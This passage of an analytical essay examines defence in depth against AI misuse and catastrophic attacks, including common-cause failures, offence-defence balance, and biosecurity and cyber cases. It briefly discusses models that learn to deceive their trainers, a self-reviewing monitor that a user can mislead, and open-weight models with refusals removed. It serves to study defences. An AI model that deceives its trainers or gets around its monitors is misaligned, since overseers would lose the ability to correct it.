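1 − (1 − *p*<sup>*n*</sup>)<sup>*N*</sup>.

This is the formula for malicious users again, with *p*<sup>*n*</sup> in place of *r*.

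Lohn's example uses weak defences that each fail 43 per cent of the time. Ten of them together let through only about one attempt in 4,600, so the chance that at least one of five attempts gets through is about 0.1 per cent.

When *p*<sup>*n*</sup> is small, the risk is roughly *N* times *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk, but adding a layer multiplies it by 0.43, so each new layer offsets a 2.3-fold increase in attempts. With 27 of these weak layers, the risk stays below 0.1 per cent against five million attempts. A millionfold increase in attempts therefore requires fewer than three times as many layers. If each layer failed only 10 per cent of the time, one more layer would offset a tenfold increase.

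Lohn gives every defence the same failure rate, which is a cautious assumption when only the average is known. Two defences that each fail 30 per cent of the time let through 9 per cent of attempts. If one fails 10 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, the average is the same but only 5 per cent get through.

A defence also fails when an attempt never encounters it. A filter on one company's model cannot stop a person who uses another company's model, so for that person *p* is 1 and the layer does not reduce the product. Of ten listed defences, there may be only two or three that a given attacker cannot avoid.

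### Blocking and delaying

Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, explains that layers can protect by blocking an attacker or by delaying one. Blocking works if at least one layer holds. Delay can work even if every layer eventually fails, provided that together they slow the attacker until somebody notices and steps in. A password's value for blocking depends on how likely an attacker is to guess it, and its value for delay depends on how long the guessing takes.

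If defenders detect an intruder at a rate *λ* and the intruder needs a time *τ* to beat each layer, the chance of beating all *n* layers unnoticed is *e*<sup>−*λτn*</sup>. When *λτ* is 1, an attacker gets through one layer unnoticed 37 per cent of the time. With 20 such layers, the chance that even one of a million attacks succeeds is about 0.2 per cent. If attackers become twice as fast while the detection rate stays the same, at least one of the million attacks is practically certain to succeed.

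Delay therefore works well against large numbers of attacks but poorly when attackers become faster relative to defenders. If both sides speed up equally, each attack's chance of success stays the same, though attackers can make more attempts. Defenders can also add delays, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions or by locking an account after failed log-ins. Attackers often move slowly to avoid setting off alerts.

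An attacker who learns is harder to stop. Suppose each layer stops the first try, but the attacker then knows how to beat it and it stays beaten. The attacker can then get through ten layers in only 20 tries. Lohn proposes detecting the attacker along the way and repairing every broken layer, so that the attacker has to start again.

His example has 15 defences and 100,000 attackers who learn. Each defence takes about 20 tries to break, and the defenders notice 5 per cent of tries. By his calculation, an attacker fails 285 times before getting through all 15, and the chance of never being noticed is 0.95<sup>285</sup>, or about one in 2.2 million. The chance that any of the 100,000 gets through is then below 5 per cent.

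That figure is too low because it is based on average luck. Some attackers will break a layer on the second or third try, leaving few failures for anyone to notice, and with 100,000 attackers the outcome depends on these lucky ones. If each try has one chance in 20 of success, and each failure has one chance in 20 of being noticed, the chance of beating one layer unnoticed is 0.05/(1 − 0.95 × 0.95), or 51 per cent. The chance of beating all 15 is about one in 22,000, so on average four or five of the attackers would get through.

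Lohn's main point still holds after the correction, since using 22 layers instead of 15 brings the risk back below 5 per cent. But the result is very sensitive to the detection rate. If the defenders noticed 2.5 per cent of attempts instead of 5, about 19 attackers would get past those 22 layers. Lohn also leaves out the fact that a repair made after catching one attacker stops any others who had found the same flaw.

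### When one cause defeats several layers

All these results come from multiplying the layers' failure rates, which is correct only if the layers fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one cause defeats several defences at once.

If three layers of defence each fail 1 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But if a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats every layer, that cause occurs in one attempt in 1,000, and adding more such layers does not stop it.

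| Layers | Attempts that get through, if independent | Chance of a breach in 100,000 attempts | Attempts that get through, if a tenth of failures are shared | Chance of a breach in 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 1 in 100 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1 in 925 | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 9.5% | about 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | about 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% |

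Three independent layers would most likely stop all of 100,000 attempts. With the shared cause, an average of 100 would get through. Even if only one failure in 1,000 had a shared cause, the chance of a breach in 100,000 attempts would be at least 63 per cent, however many layers there were.

*SAGE* (2026), a paper on guardrails for generative AI, contains the general rule. Let *γ* be the probability that a common cause defeats every layer, and let *ε*<sub>1</sub>, *ε*<sub>2</sub> and so on be the layers' failure rates otherwise. The chance that all of them fail is then at most

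*γ* + (1 − *γ*)*ε*<sub>1</sub>*ε*<sub>2</sub>…

Adding layers reduces the product of their individual failure rates but does not change the shared failure rate, *γ*. To keep the chance of a breach in 100,000 attempts at or below 1 per cent, a defender needs a joint failure rate of about one in 10 million, which no number of layers can achieve unless *γ* is below that level. Defenders can lower *γ* by making the layers different, with separate vendors, training data and rules.

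The table also makes the defence look stronger than it is, because its figures are based on attempts hitting the shared weakness by chance, once in 1,000 times. An attacker who discovers the weakness can use it every time and tell others about it.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan from the grid. The three reactors that were running shut down as they should, and emergency diesel generators started up to power the cooling. Less than an hour later a tsunami some 14 metres high reached the plant, whose designers had allowed for about 6 metres. Water flooded the basements that housed most of the generators, much of the switchgear and some of the batteries. Only one of the plant's 13 emergency generators could still supply power. The fuel melted in three reactors, and hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings.

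Thirteen generators gave less protection than their number suggested because they were on the same coastline, where one event could disable many of them. If each had instead had a 1 per cent chance of failing when needed, independently of the others, the chance that a particular 12 would all fail would have been one in 10<sup>24</sup>.

The plant's backup generators did have some variety. Two of those that failed to deliver power were air-cooled and stayed dry, but the switchgear that carried their current was in a basement that flooded. The Onagawa plant, farther up the coast, was closer to the centre of the earthquake but stood on higher ground, and it shut down safely. The weakness at Fukushima was also the long-standing kind that Reason described. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible, but had not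 strengthened the plant against it.

The wave reached that basement by chance. An attacker would go looking for one.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Generators in neighbouring basements obviously share a risk. It is less obvious that people who work separately can make the same mistakes. In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers proposed making software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a vote among their outputs. This works as promised only if the versions fail independently.

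Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and did not discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more cases.

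Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 cases in which two or more failed together. There were 1,255 such cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

The shared faults the researchers first examined all involved programs from both universities, so the students had not picked up their mistakes from a common teacher. Some were errors of geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. The most experienced programmer, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others.

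Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the voting scheme, objected that stricter working methods would have removed most of these faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that nobody had shown this. They pointed to a NASA study of 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one Avizienis preferred, which had also found that failures were not independent.

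Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee used a mathematical model in 1985 to argue that some cases are hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the model to AI systems that check one another's work. The chance that two systems both err on a case is the product of their average error rates plus a covariance, which measures how much the same cases tend to be difficult for both.

Suppose that two filters each miss 90 per cent of the hardest 1 per cent of attempts, and only 0.1 per cent of the rest. Each misses about 1 per cent overall, so if their failures were independent, about one attempt in 10,000 would get past both. Because both filters struggle with the same attempts, the true figure is about 81 in 10,000, and the second filter adds little protection. These averages also understate the risk from an attacker, who will try to make every attempt one of the hard ones.

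AI systems may make the same mistakes as one another more often than people do. Ghanem cites research by Goel and colleagues, who found that language models' errors become more alike as the models improve. Buying models from two vendors does not guarantee independent opinions if both vendors trained them on much the same public data.

Filters against AI misuse could share failures in this way. In Anthropic's self-assessment method, Claude reviews its own conversations, so a user who has convinced Claude that a dangerous request is innocent may also have convinced the reviewer. Anthropic's published detection rates cannot show whether this happens, because they leave out these shared failures.

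### Shared failures among AI safety methods

Training a model to refuse harmful requests is usually the first layer against misuse, and the same kind of training is meant to keep the model itself from doing harm. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine how far different methods of this kind would fail together. If ten methods each had a 10 per cent chance of failing, all ten would fail together one time in 10 billion if their failures were independent, and one time in ten if their failures were perfectly correlated. With perfect correlation, a single method with a 1 per cent failure rate would fail a tenth as often as all ten combined.

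Dung and Mai take seven methods and seven conditions that might defeat them, and judge which condition threatens which method. The three methods that are cheapest to use today train a model on ratings from people, on ratings from another AI, or on supervision from a weaker system. Five of the seven conditions threaten all three:

- a very large or sudden jump in AI capability
- a model that learns early in training to deceive its trainers
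- narrow retraining that produces bad behaviour in general
- tasks whose results are as hard to judge as to produce
- good behaviour in training that does not carry over to new situations.

All three methods add feedback to models that developers first trained in the same way, so the overlap is unsurprising.

Other pairs look better, such as debate and representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the internal patterns behind a model's behaviour. Dung and Mai judge that only one of the seven conditions, the failure of good behaviour to carry over, clearly threatens both. They recommend giving priority to methods that fail in unusual ways, even over methods that fail less often.

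Suppose an existing layer of defence fails 1 per cent of the time. If a new layer also fails 1 per cent of the time but shares half its failures with the old one, both fail together about 0.5 per cent of the time. If the new layer is much worse and fails 10 per cent of the time, but independently of the old one, both fail together 0.1 per cent of the time.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and the entries in their comparison are judgements from the literature. Two methods that can fail under the same condition need not fail in the same instance, so the comparison shows where shared failures are possible but does not estimate *γ*. The analysis is also more about AI systems that go wrong on their own than about people who misuse them. It still bears on misuse because several kinds of safety training on one model may count as little more than one layer.

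### RAND's four lines against biological attack

Layers against a biological attack belong to many different companies, agencies and countries, so they ought to differ more than 27 student programs. The strategy that RAND published in August 2026 addresses attacks at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. Steph Guerra, its lead author, groups its nine measures into four lines of defence:

- **Information**: safeguards on AI models, including open ones, and managed access to sensitive tools and data.
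- **Materials**: screening of customers and of orders, such as orders for synthetic DNA.
- **Early detection**: monitoring of AI use as it happens, and sharing of warning signs.
- **Response**: early warning of an outbreak, rapid medical action, and attribution, which means working out who was responsible.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four lines of defence stops 90 per cent of serious attempts. If they failed independently, one attempt in 10,000 would get past all four. But at least four things could make them fail together.

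One shared failure comes from models that run on the attacker's own computer. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its refusals has bypassed the information line of defence. No company can see the conversations, so monitoring of AI use, which is part of early detection, fails too. The checks on materials remain in place, since nobody can download a chemical or a strand of DNA. In War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a researcher argues that AI will not let anyone manufacture a virus without access to the biology supply chain. That makes these checks more valuable as safeguards on models weaken. But AI may weaken the checks as well. In a RAND podcast (2026), Guerra listed help in getting round them as one of the main risks from AI.

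A second shared cause of failure is an attacker with money or credentials. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* reproduces RAND's finding that access controls on both information and materials might not stop well-resourced groups. A trusted scientist could also pass both kinds of control, because managed access exists to let such people in. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters case would have passed almost any check on customers.

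RAND proposes deterrence against powerful attackers. Guerra says that model safeguards alone won't slow a sophisticated state programme, but early detection and attribution might, because a state has something to lose. A trusted insider from Bostrom's residual would defeat both the deterrent and the controls on information and materials. Defenders would then have to rely on noticing odd behaviour beforehand and treating the sick afterwards.

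Novelty is a third shared cause of failure. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) describes AI design tools that can help engineer molecules unknown in nature. Such an agent may match nothing on a screening list, and there may be no immunity in the population and no vaccine. A second supplier does not add a second layer of defence if its screening program misses the same agents as the first supplier's.

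The fourth shared failure is geography. An attacker can avoid both defences by working in a country where nobody screens orders or monitors AI use, which is why RAND wants international agreement.

The table sets these causes against the four lines. The entries are judgements based on RAND's description of the lines, and nobody has measured them.

| Shared cause | Information | Materials | Early detection | Response |
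|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model on the attacker's computer | Fails | Mostly holds | Weaker | Holds |
| State programme | Fails | Fails | Weaker | Holds, and may deter |
| Trusted insider whom nothing deters | Fails | Fails | Weaker | Medical part holds |
| New kind of agent | Partly holds | Weaker | Partly holds | Weaker |
| Country outside the agreement | Weaker | Fails | Weaker | Holds |

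The response line shares the fewest causes of failure with the others, because doctors can treat an infection without knowing how the attacker got hold of the pathogen. The researcher in War on the Rocks calls the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses the cornerstone of defence. But response begins only after people are ill, so it can limit a disaster but not prevent one.

A small share of attackers can account for most of the risk. Suppose that 95 of every 100 serious attempts face all four lines of defence, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of success. The other 5 come from people whom controls on information and materials do not stop, and each has a one in 100 chance. The overall chance of success per attempt is then about six in 10,000, and those 5 attempts account for more than 80 per cent of the expected successes. Strengthening the controls on information and materials would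 not reduce that share.

Early detection may be the best place to look for improvement. RAND points out that an attacker who questions several AI models and orders from several suppliers leaves signs that look suspicious only when viewed together. Each firm sees only a few tries, so in Lohn's terms the detection rate stays low until somebody combines the records. RAND says no single company, agency or country can build a system to do this alone, and Guerra describes today's safeguards as fragmented and not designed to work together. However, if every firm relied on one central system, a flaw in that system or a corrupt employee would become a common cause of failure.

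### What imperfect independence still buys

Extra layers still help when they share some failures. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single program failed on average 7 times in 10,000. When three versions voted, the failure rate fell to 4 in 100,000, about a 17th of the single-program rate. Independent failures would have brought it down to roughly one in a million, but the versions shared some mistakes. Knight and Leveson warned only against relying on the technique for extremely high reliability.

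*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, which wrote 48 versions of the same missile program. A million tests again revealed many shared failures, often where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Voting among three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This threefold reduction, compared with seventeenfold for the students' programs, fits the worry that AI systems make similar mistakes, though the two experiments differ in other ways. Still, 11,844 of the voting groups had no failures in the tests.

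Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that layers of defence can do better than independent ones if their designers deliberately make them different, so that each is strong where another is weak. A filter that reads requests and a supplier who checks a buyer's address are unlikely to fail on the same cases. This gives some support to LeCun's remark that openness is safer because it fosters diversity, since defenders who use different systems share fewer blind spots than defenders who all use one. But attackers also benefit from diversity, because they can choose the system that suits them.

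A large majority contributes to defence in depth by adding layers that fail in different ways, so a million careful companies that all install the same filter add only one layer.

The number of attempts matters as much as the layers. In the example with three layers and a shared cause, 100,000 attempts make a breach practically certain, but ten attempts carry a risk of only 1 per cent, compared with almost 10 per cent for a single one of those layers. If serious attempts at catastrophic misuse are as rare as they appear from the record so far, ordinary layers with ordinary shared weaknesses may hold for a long time. The fourth step of the argument therefore depends on the product of *γ* and the number of attempts. A failure is more likely than not when that product is above 1, and unlikely when it is well below 1 and the layers are otherwise strong.

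Defenders can estimate how many attempts they detect, but *γ* is much harder to estimate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence when failure rates are extremely low. Anyone who multiplies the failure rates of several layers to get a one-in-a-billion risk is therefore assuming independence, which testing cannot confirm at such low rates.

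## When more and richer defenders do win

A large and rich majority can add layers to a defence, and it can also look for the holes in each layer and close them. If it closes holes faster than attackers find them, the attackers may run out of ways in. This is the most favourable version of LeCun's claim, and it is right under some conditions.

Much depends on the offence-defence balance, the relative cost of attack and defence, which Bengio raised against LeCun. The idea comes from the study of war, where the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones gave the example of a state that must invest $3 million to defeat a defender who has invested $1 million, a balance of 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, point out that this definition treats the ratio as fixed, so $6 million would be just enough to defeat $2 million. They argue that the ratio often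 changes as both sides spend more.

Extending a wall from half of a border to the whole border doubles its cost but makes it far more than twice as useful, because attackers can no longer go around the end. In 1940 Germany got past the Maginot Line, France's fortifications along part of its eastern border, by invading through Belgium. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

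Their model of a ground invasion makes this precise. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly over ten points. The attacker concentrates its troops and loses two soldiers for every defender it overcomes. Let one unit be the largest force that can usefully fight at one point. If each side has one unit, the defender has a tenth of a unit at each point, and the attacker gets 0.8 of a unit through. With two units each, the attacker can attack at two points and get 1.2 units through. With five units each, the defender has half a unit at each point, which is enough to stop the attacker completely.

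### Ten flaws and two searches

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in software. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the defenders do not. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them, and the defenders find *D* and repair them all. If both sides search at random and independently, the defenders will have missed a share (*N* − *D*)/*N* of whatever the attacker finds. The expected number of zero-days is therefore

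*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*,

where neither *A* nor *D* can be larger than *N*.

The table applies this to a program with ten flaws. The third column gives the chance of at least one zero-day, assuming each side finds exactly the stated number of flaws.

| Flaws each side finds | Expected zero-days | Chance of at least one | Flaws an attacker must find to expect one zero-day against these defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
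| 1 | 0.9 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | over 99% | 2 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% | 5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | impossible |

More spending on both sides helps the attacker at first, because two small random searches rarely turn up the same flaws. The attacker does best when each side finds half of the ten flaws. Beyond that, the attacker mostly rediscovers flaws the defenders have already repaired, and once the defenders have found all ten, they are safe from an attacker with any budget. The last column shows the balance. To expect a zero-day, an attacker needs to find two flaws if the defenders have found five, but all ten if the defenders have found nine.

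Defenders with enough money can therefore win outright, but only late in the search. Where one failure could be catastrophic, the chance of at least one zero-day matters more than the expected number, and that chance hardly falls until the defenders have found nearly all the flaws. If they have found eight of ten flaws and the attacker has found only one, there is still a 20 per cent chance that the defenders missed it.

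The model's assumption of independent searches may be too pessimistic. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools might overlap more than people do in the flaws they find, which would favour the defenders. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, describes the two extremes using a strong defensive AI that has dealt with a million possible methods of attack and a weaker offensive AI that thinks of a thousand. If they search independently, one of the thousand may well lie outside the million, but if the stronger system finds everything that the weaker one finds, the attacker has no method that the defender hasn't dealt with. LeCun's expectation that good people will have the more powerful AI is much more reassuring in the second case.

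The model also applies only when the number of places to defend is limited. Missile defence is Garfinkel and Dafoe's counterexample. If each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of hitting its missile and the defender fires two at each, a quarter of the missiles get through on average, which is one out of four or 100 out of 400. Doubling both sides' spending therefore doubles the damage, and the defender can't fill the sky with interceptors because they would get in one another's way. Requests to an AI model may be more like missiles than like software flaws, since an attacker can reword a request endlessly.

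### Finding flaws and fixing them

The third assumption is that nobody adds new flaws during the contest. But developers change their software all the time, and Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defenders win in the long run only if they find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

In two models from 2026, new flaws keep appearing. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the typical number of open flaws stays the same if AI speeds up attackers and defenders equally, and grows substantially if only the attackers use it. But even with an equal speedup, if attackers exploit each open flaw four times as fast, four times as many attacks should succeed in a year.

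*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds that the expected number of exploits stays finite only while attackers' activity grows slowly enough. The limit on that growth depends on whichever is slower, the rate at which defenders find flaws or the rate at which they can patch them after keeping up with new ones. If patching is already slower, finding flaws ten times as fast helps little.

That is roughly what happened in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations its Mythos model to search their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that some 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. By the time of the report, it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down to give them more time to write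 fixes. The number patched is low partly because most of the reports were still inside the usual 90 days that developers get before publication, and because some patches come out without an announcement. But Anthropic says that progress, which used to depend on finding flaws, now depends on checking, reporting and repairing them.

Security expert Schneier (2026) was more critical in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He noted that almost none of the flaws had been patched, found something "fishy" about the data, and objected that Anthropic would not release details.

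Firefox is the most encouraging case. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an earlier Claude model had led to 22 security fixes in one version of the browser, and that Mythos led to 271 in a version released that April. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and said defenders could "finally find them all". Holley was forecasting the outcome in the bottom row of the table. Mozilla also said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found, which is mild evidence that strong and weak searchers find the same kinds of flaw. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favours defenders, assuming they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

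Mozilla writes its browser and sends out the updates, so it can fix flaws and deliver the fixes itself. Companies repairing their own code have the same advantage. Anthropic says its customers used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, faster than the open-source projects, which mostly rely on volunteers.

### Who gets the better defence

The majority is well funded as a whole, but its money is unevenly spread. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes "trailing-edge" organisations, which run old software, employ few security staff and install patches late. It cites a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent had adopted two-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity, and 19 per cent had given any staff security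 training in the past year.

Murphy and Stone think such firms have mostly survived because attacking them was not worth the trouble. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has a 5 per cent chance of bringing in $50,000, for an expected gain of $2,500. If it takes $10,000 of a skilled criminal's time, it is not worth attempting. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the firm becomes a target even though its defences have not changed.

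A good defence often exists before an attack succeeds. In 2017 the WannaCry worm spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched about two months earlier. It infected hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. A lone security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, greatly limited the damage and protected many people, but he could not help those whose files the worm had already encrypted.

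Money alone does not fix slow patching. In March 2017 the credit reporting agency Equifax was warned about a flaw in a common piece of web software. Its staff patched most systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May and stayed for 76 days, taking the records of about 148 million Americans. Equifax had plenty of revenue, a security executive and regular audits, and an earlier audit had recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory of its systems.

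Murphy and Stone acknowledge that AI could have kept that inventory. They also expect AI review of new code to favour defenders in the long run, and firms that buy software from a well-defended company benefit from its patches. But Murphy and Stone doubt that this will soon protect companies that lag behind, since most code in use is already written and every company has to fit monitoring tools to its own systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that defenders in critical sectors are slow to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to check the tools' quality, whereas attackers can use unreliable tools freely.

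Access to the strongest tools has been uneven too. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join the first 50. Together they are a tiny share of the organisations with something to protect. But Anthropic chose the first partners because many others depend on their software, and repairing a shared library once can protect millions of people.

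### "Lucky once"

People often answer the argument that defenders outnumber attackers by saying that the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. The best-known version comes from the Irish Republican Army (IRA). On 12 October 1984 its bomb exploded in the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where Margaret Thatcher and senior ministers were staying for the Conservative Party conference. The Home Secretary told MPs that the purpose was to kill most of the Cabinet (Hansard, 1984). The bomb killed five people and injured 34 (McIntyre, 2024), but Thatcher survived. The IRA's statement told her that "we only have to be lucky once" and that she would have to be lucky always (Mac Eoin, *IRA bombs British Cabinet in Brighton*).

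An attacker who can keep trying forever will eventually succeed, but capture can end the attempts first. Suppose each attempt has a chance *s* of succeeding and a chance *c* of ending in the attacker's capture, and that otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of ever succeeding is then *s*/(*s* + *c*). If *s* is 5 per cent, eventual success is certain when *c* is zero, but its chance falls to 20 per cent when *c* is 20 per cent.

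In 1985 the police arrested Patrick Magee, who had planted the Brighton bomb. The IRA fired mortars at Downing Street in 1991 but had not killed a prime minister by the time of the peace agreement in 1998. The British government had to be lucky only until the campaign ended, and politics helped to end it. Killing a prime minister also would not have been a catastrophe on the scale of an engineered pandemic. The British state continued to function after an assassin killed Prime Minister Spencer Perceval in 1812.

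However, catching one group does not stop the next, so arrests give lasting safety only if there are few attackers or if the arrests deter the rest.

Lohn also qualifies the saying. An attacker needs only one successful campaign, but that campaign must get past every defence, and a failed attempt may reveal the attacker's methods. An attacker who wants to stay inside a network has to break in again each time the defenders throw them out. A defender may also need only to delay an attack until a crisis has passed.

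Lohn collects nine arguments from the literature that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Attackers choose their targets, timing and goals, and their targets are easy to find. Defenders have more bureaucracy, need their systems to stay reliable, and have weaknesses that recur or run through whole systems. But defenders also design the networks that attackers have to cross, can watch what happens inside them, can run as much computing power there as they can afford, and can keep backups so that damage is not permanent. Attacks also take time, are mostly illegal and risk retaliation.

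The argument closest to LeCun's is that defenders outnumber attackers. Nearly everyone has a computer to protect, so when one defender spots a method of attack, all the others can soon watch for it. Criminals who share tools risk revealing them to defenders too. Because so many people buy security products, companies can also afford to make better ones. The majority here protects people by pooling what it learns, so an extra member can make the others safer.

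Lohn concludes that computer security has too many sides for a single answer about whether AI favors offense or defense. Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University had made a similar argument in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), which holds that the balance can be sensibly discussed only for a particular operation, with particular goals and opponents. Breaking into an information system is often cheap, but causing physical damage is much harder. The attacker has to understand the machinery as well as the computers that control it, and much of that knowledge is in engineers' heads.

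Her main example is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant. She estimates that it probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and it set the nuclear programme back by less than three months. She thinks most failures of defence so far have been failures of management, which a well-run majority could correct. But she also warns against complacency. Both sides valued the outcome far above what they spent, so attackers can think an attack worthwhile even when it costs them more than it costs the defender.

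### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group, and North Korea rejects the accusation. Binance had money, a security team and every reason to be careful, so the case is a fair test of what a rich defender can do.

The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the company's account. In June the attackers infected an engineer's computer with malware through a tampered software installation. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers had learned about the engineer's role and colleagues. In September they posed as recruiters and persuaded another employee to download a coding exercise that contained malware. On 20 October they used that employee's computer and one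 of Binance's own AI tools to take over two more engineers' machines. One had permission to deploy software on the systems that sign withdrawals, and the attackers used that permission nine days later.

Binance had caught the first intrusion, and it says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks that year. If each of the 58 counts as one attempt, it stopped over 98 per cent of them and still suffered what is probably the largest cryptocurrency theft ever. Goncalo Magalhaes of the security firm Immunefi said in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) that AI had made weaknesses easy to find, "while fixing them still runs at human speed". The theft fits his point only loosely, since the attackers got in mainly by deceiving people.

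The aftermath supports LeCun better. Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) reports that other companies helped freeze close to $3 billion within a day. They could do this because the issuers of some digital coins can block transfers. Binance began reopening withdrawals three days after the theft and soon replaced 98 per cent of the affected assets with its own money. The loss could not exceed what was in the wallets, and Binance had enough to cover it.

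The theft still harmed others, because a loss that a company can absorb may add to a danger that the rest of the world cannot. *Cyber Heist*, by Yaffe-Bellany and Volz, reports an estimate that the thieves had moved $2.4 billion beyond the reach of any issuer. Help Net Security notes that such money is believed to help pay for North Korea's nuclear weapons.

### Software and pathogens

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) point out in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that the same AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result depends on defenders being able to cover nearly every opening. They left attacks with pathogens for later work, and the comparison with software fails in several ways.

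The first is speed. A thief can take only what the victim has, but an epidemic keeps growing until someone stops it. If cases double every week, they multiply about a thousandfold in ten weeks and a millionfold in twenty. Wealth can be very valuable here, because a society that responds in ten weeks instead of twenty faces about a thousandth of the cases. But it has to spend the money beforehand, on laboratories, factories and stockpiles that may never be needed. Software can also spread harm quickly, as the WannaCry worm did.

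Once an attack has begun, a biological one can be harder to detect than a hack. Binance could see its money leaving, whereas people can pass on an infection before they feel ill, and the first cases may look like an ordinary illness. Before the attack, though, a biological weapon may be easier to detect. Murphy and Stone observe that making one requires access to a laboratory, whereas a hacker needs only a laptop. The police therefore have more to notice, and fewer people can attempt it.

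Biological weaknesses take longer to repair than software flaws. Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos takes two weeks to patch on average, and every user can then copy the patch at almost no cost. The first fully tested Covid vaccines arrived in record time, yet the first authorisation in a Western country came about 11 months after the virus's genome was published. Factories then had to make billions of doses, and nurses had to inject them one person at a time. Defenders also can't work through a complete list of threats, because nobody knows every agent an attacker might use. Protection that does not depend on the agent, such as good masks and filtered air, comes closer to covering them all.

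Finally, defenders can undo much of the damage to software, for instance by restoring files from backups or refunding stolen money, whereas nobody can reverse a death. Lohn notes that many scholars regard the effects of cyberattacks so far as small and reversible, though attacks on computers could in principle cause disasters elsewhere, such as in hospitals or power grids.

Defenders with greater numbers and more money therefore win when harm is slow or stays local, when they can share what protects them, and when they can see an attack in time to respond. Firefox meets these conditions well. Equifax could have met them but did not, because it was slow to notice the intruders. These conditions sometimes hold in biology too. Smallpox usually spread slowly enough for health workers to find each patient's contacts, its rash was hard to miss, and one cheap vaccine worked everywhere. With these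 advantages, health workers around the world eradicated smallpox by the end of the 1970s, against a virus that nobody had chosen or altered to defeat them.

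## What a record without disasters can show

A period without disasters is good evidence for a defence only if a weak defence would probably have failed during that time. The World Health Organization certified a country as free of smallpox only after health workers had searched for at least two years after the last known case without finding another. That was strong evidence because smallpox that was still spreading would have produced new patients every few weeks. Attacks with engineered pathogens could be dangerously likely and still leave decades without a catastrophe, so the fact that nobody has yet caused one does not show that the defences work, though people often conclude that it does.

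### The rule of three

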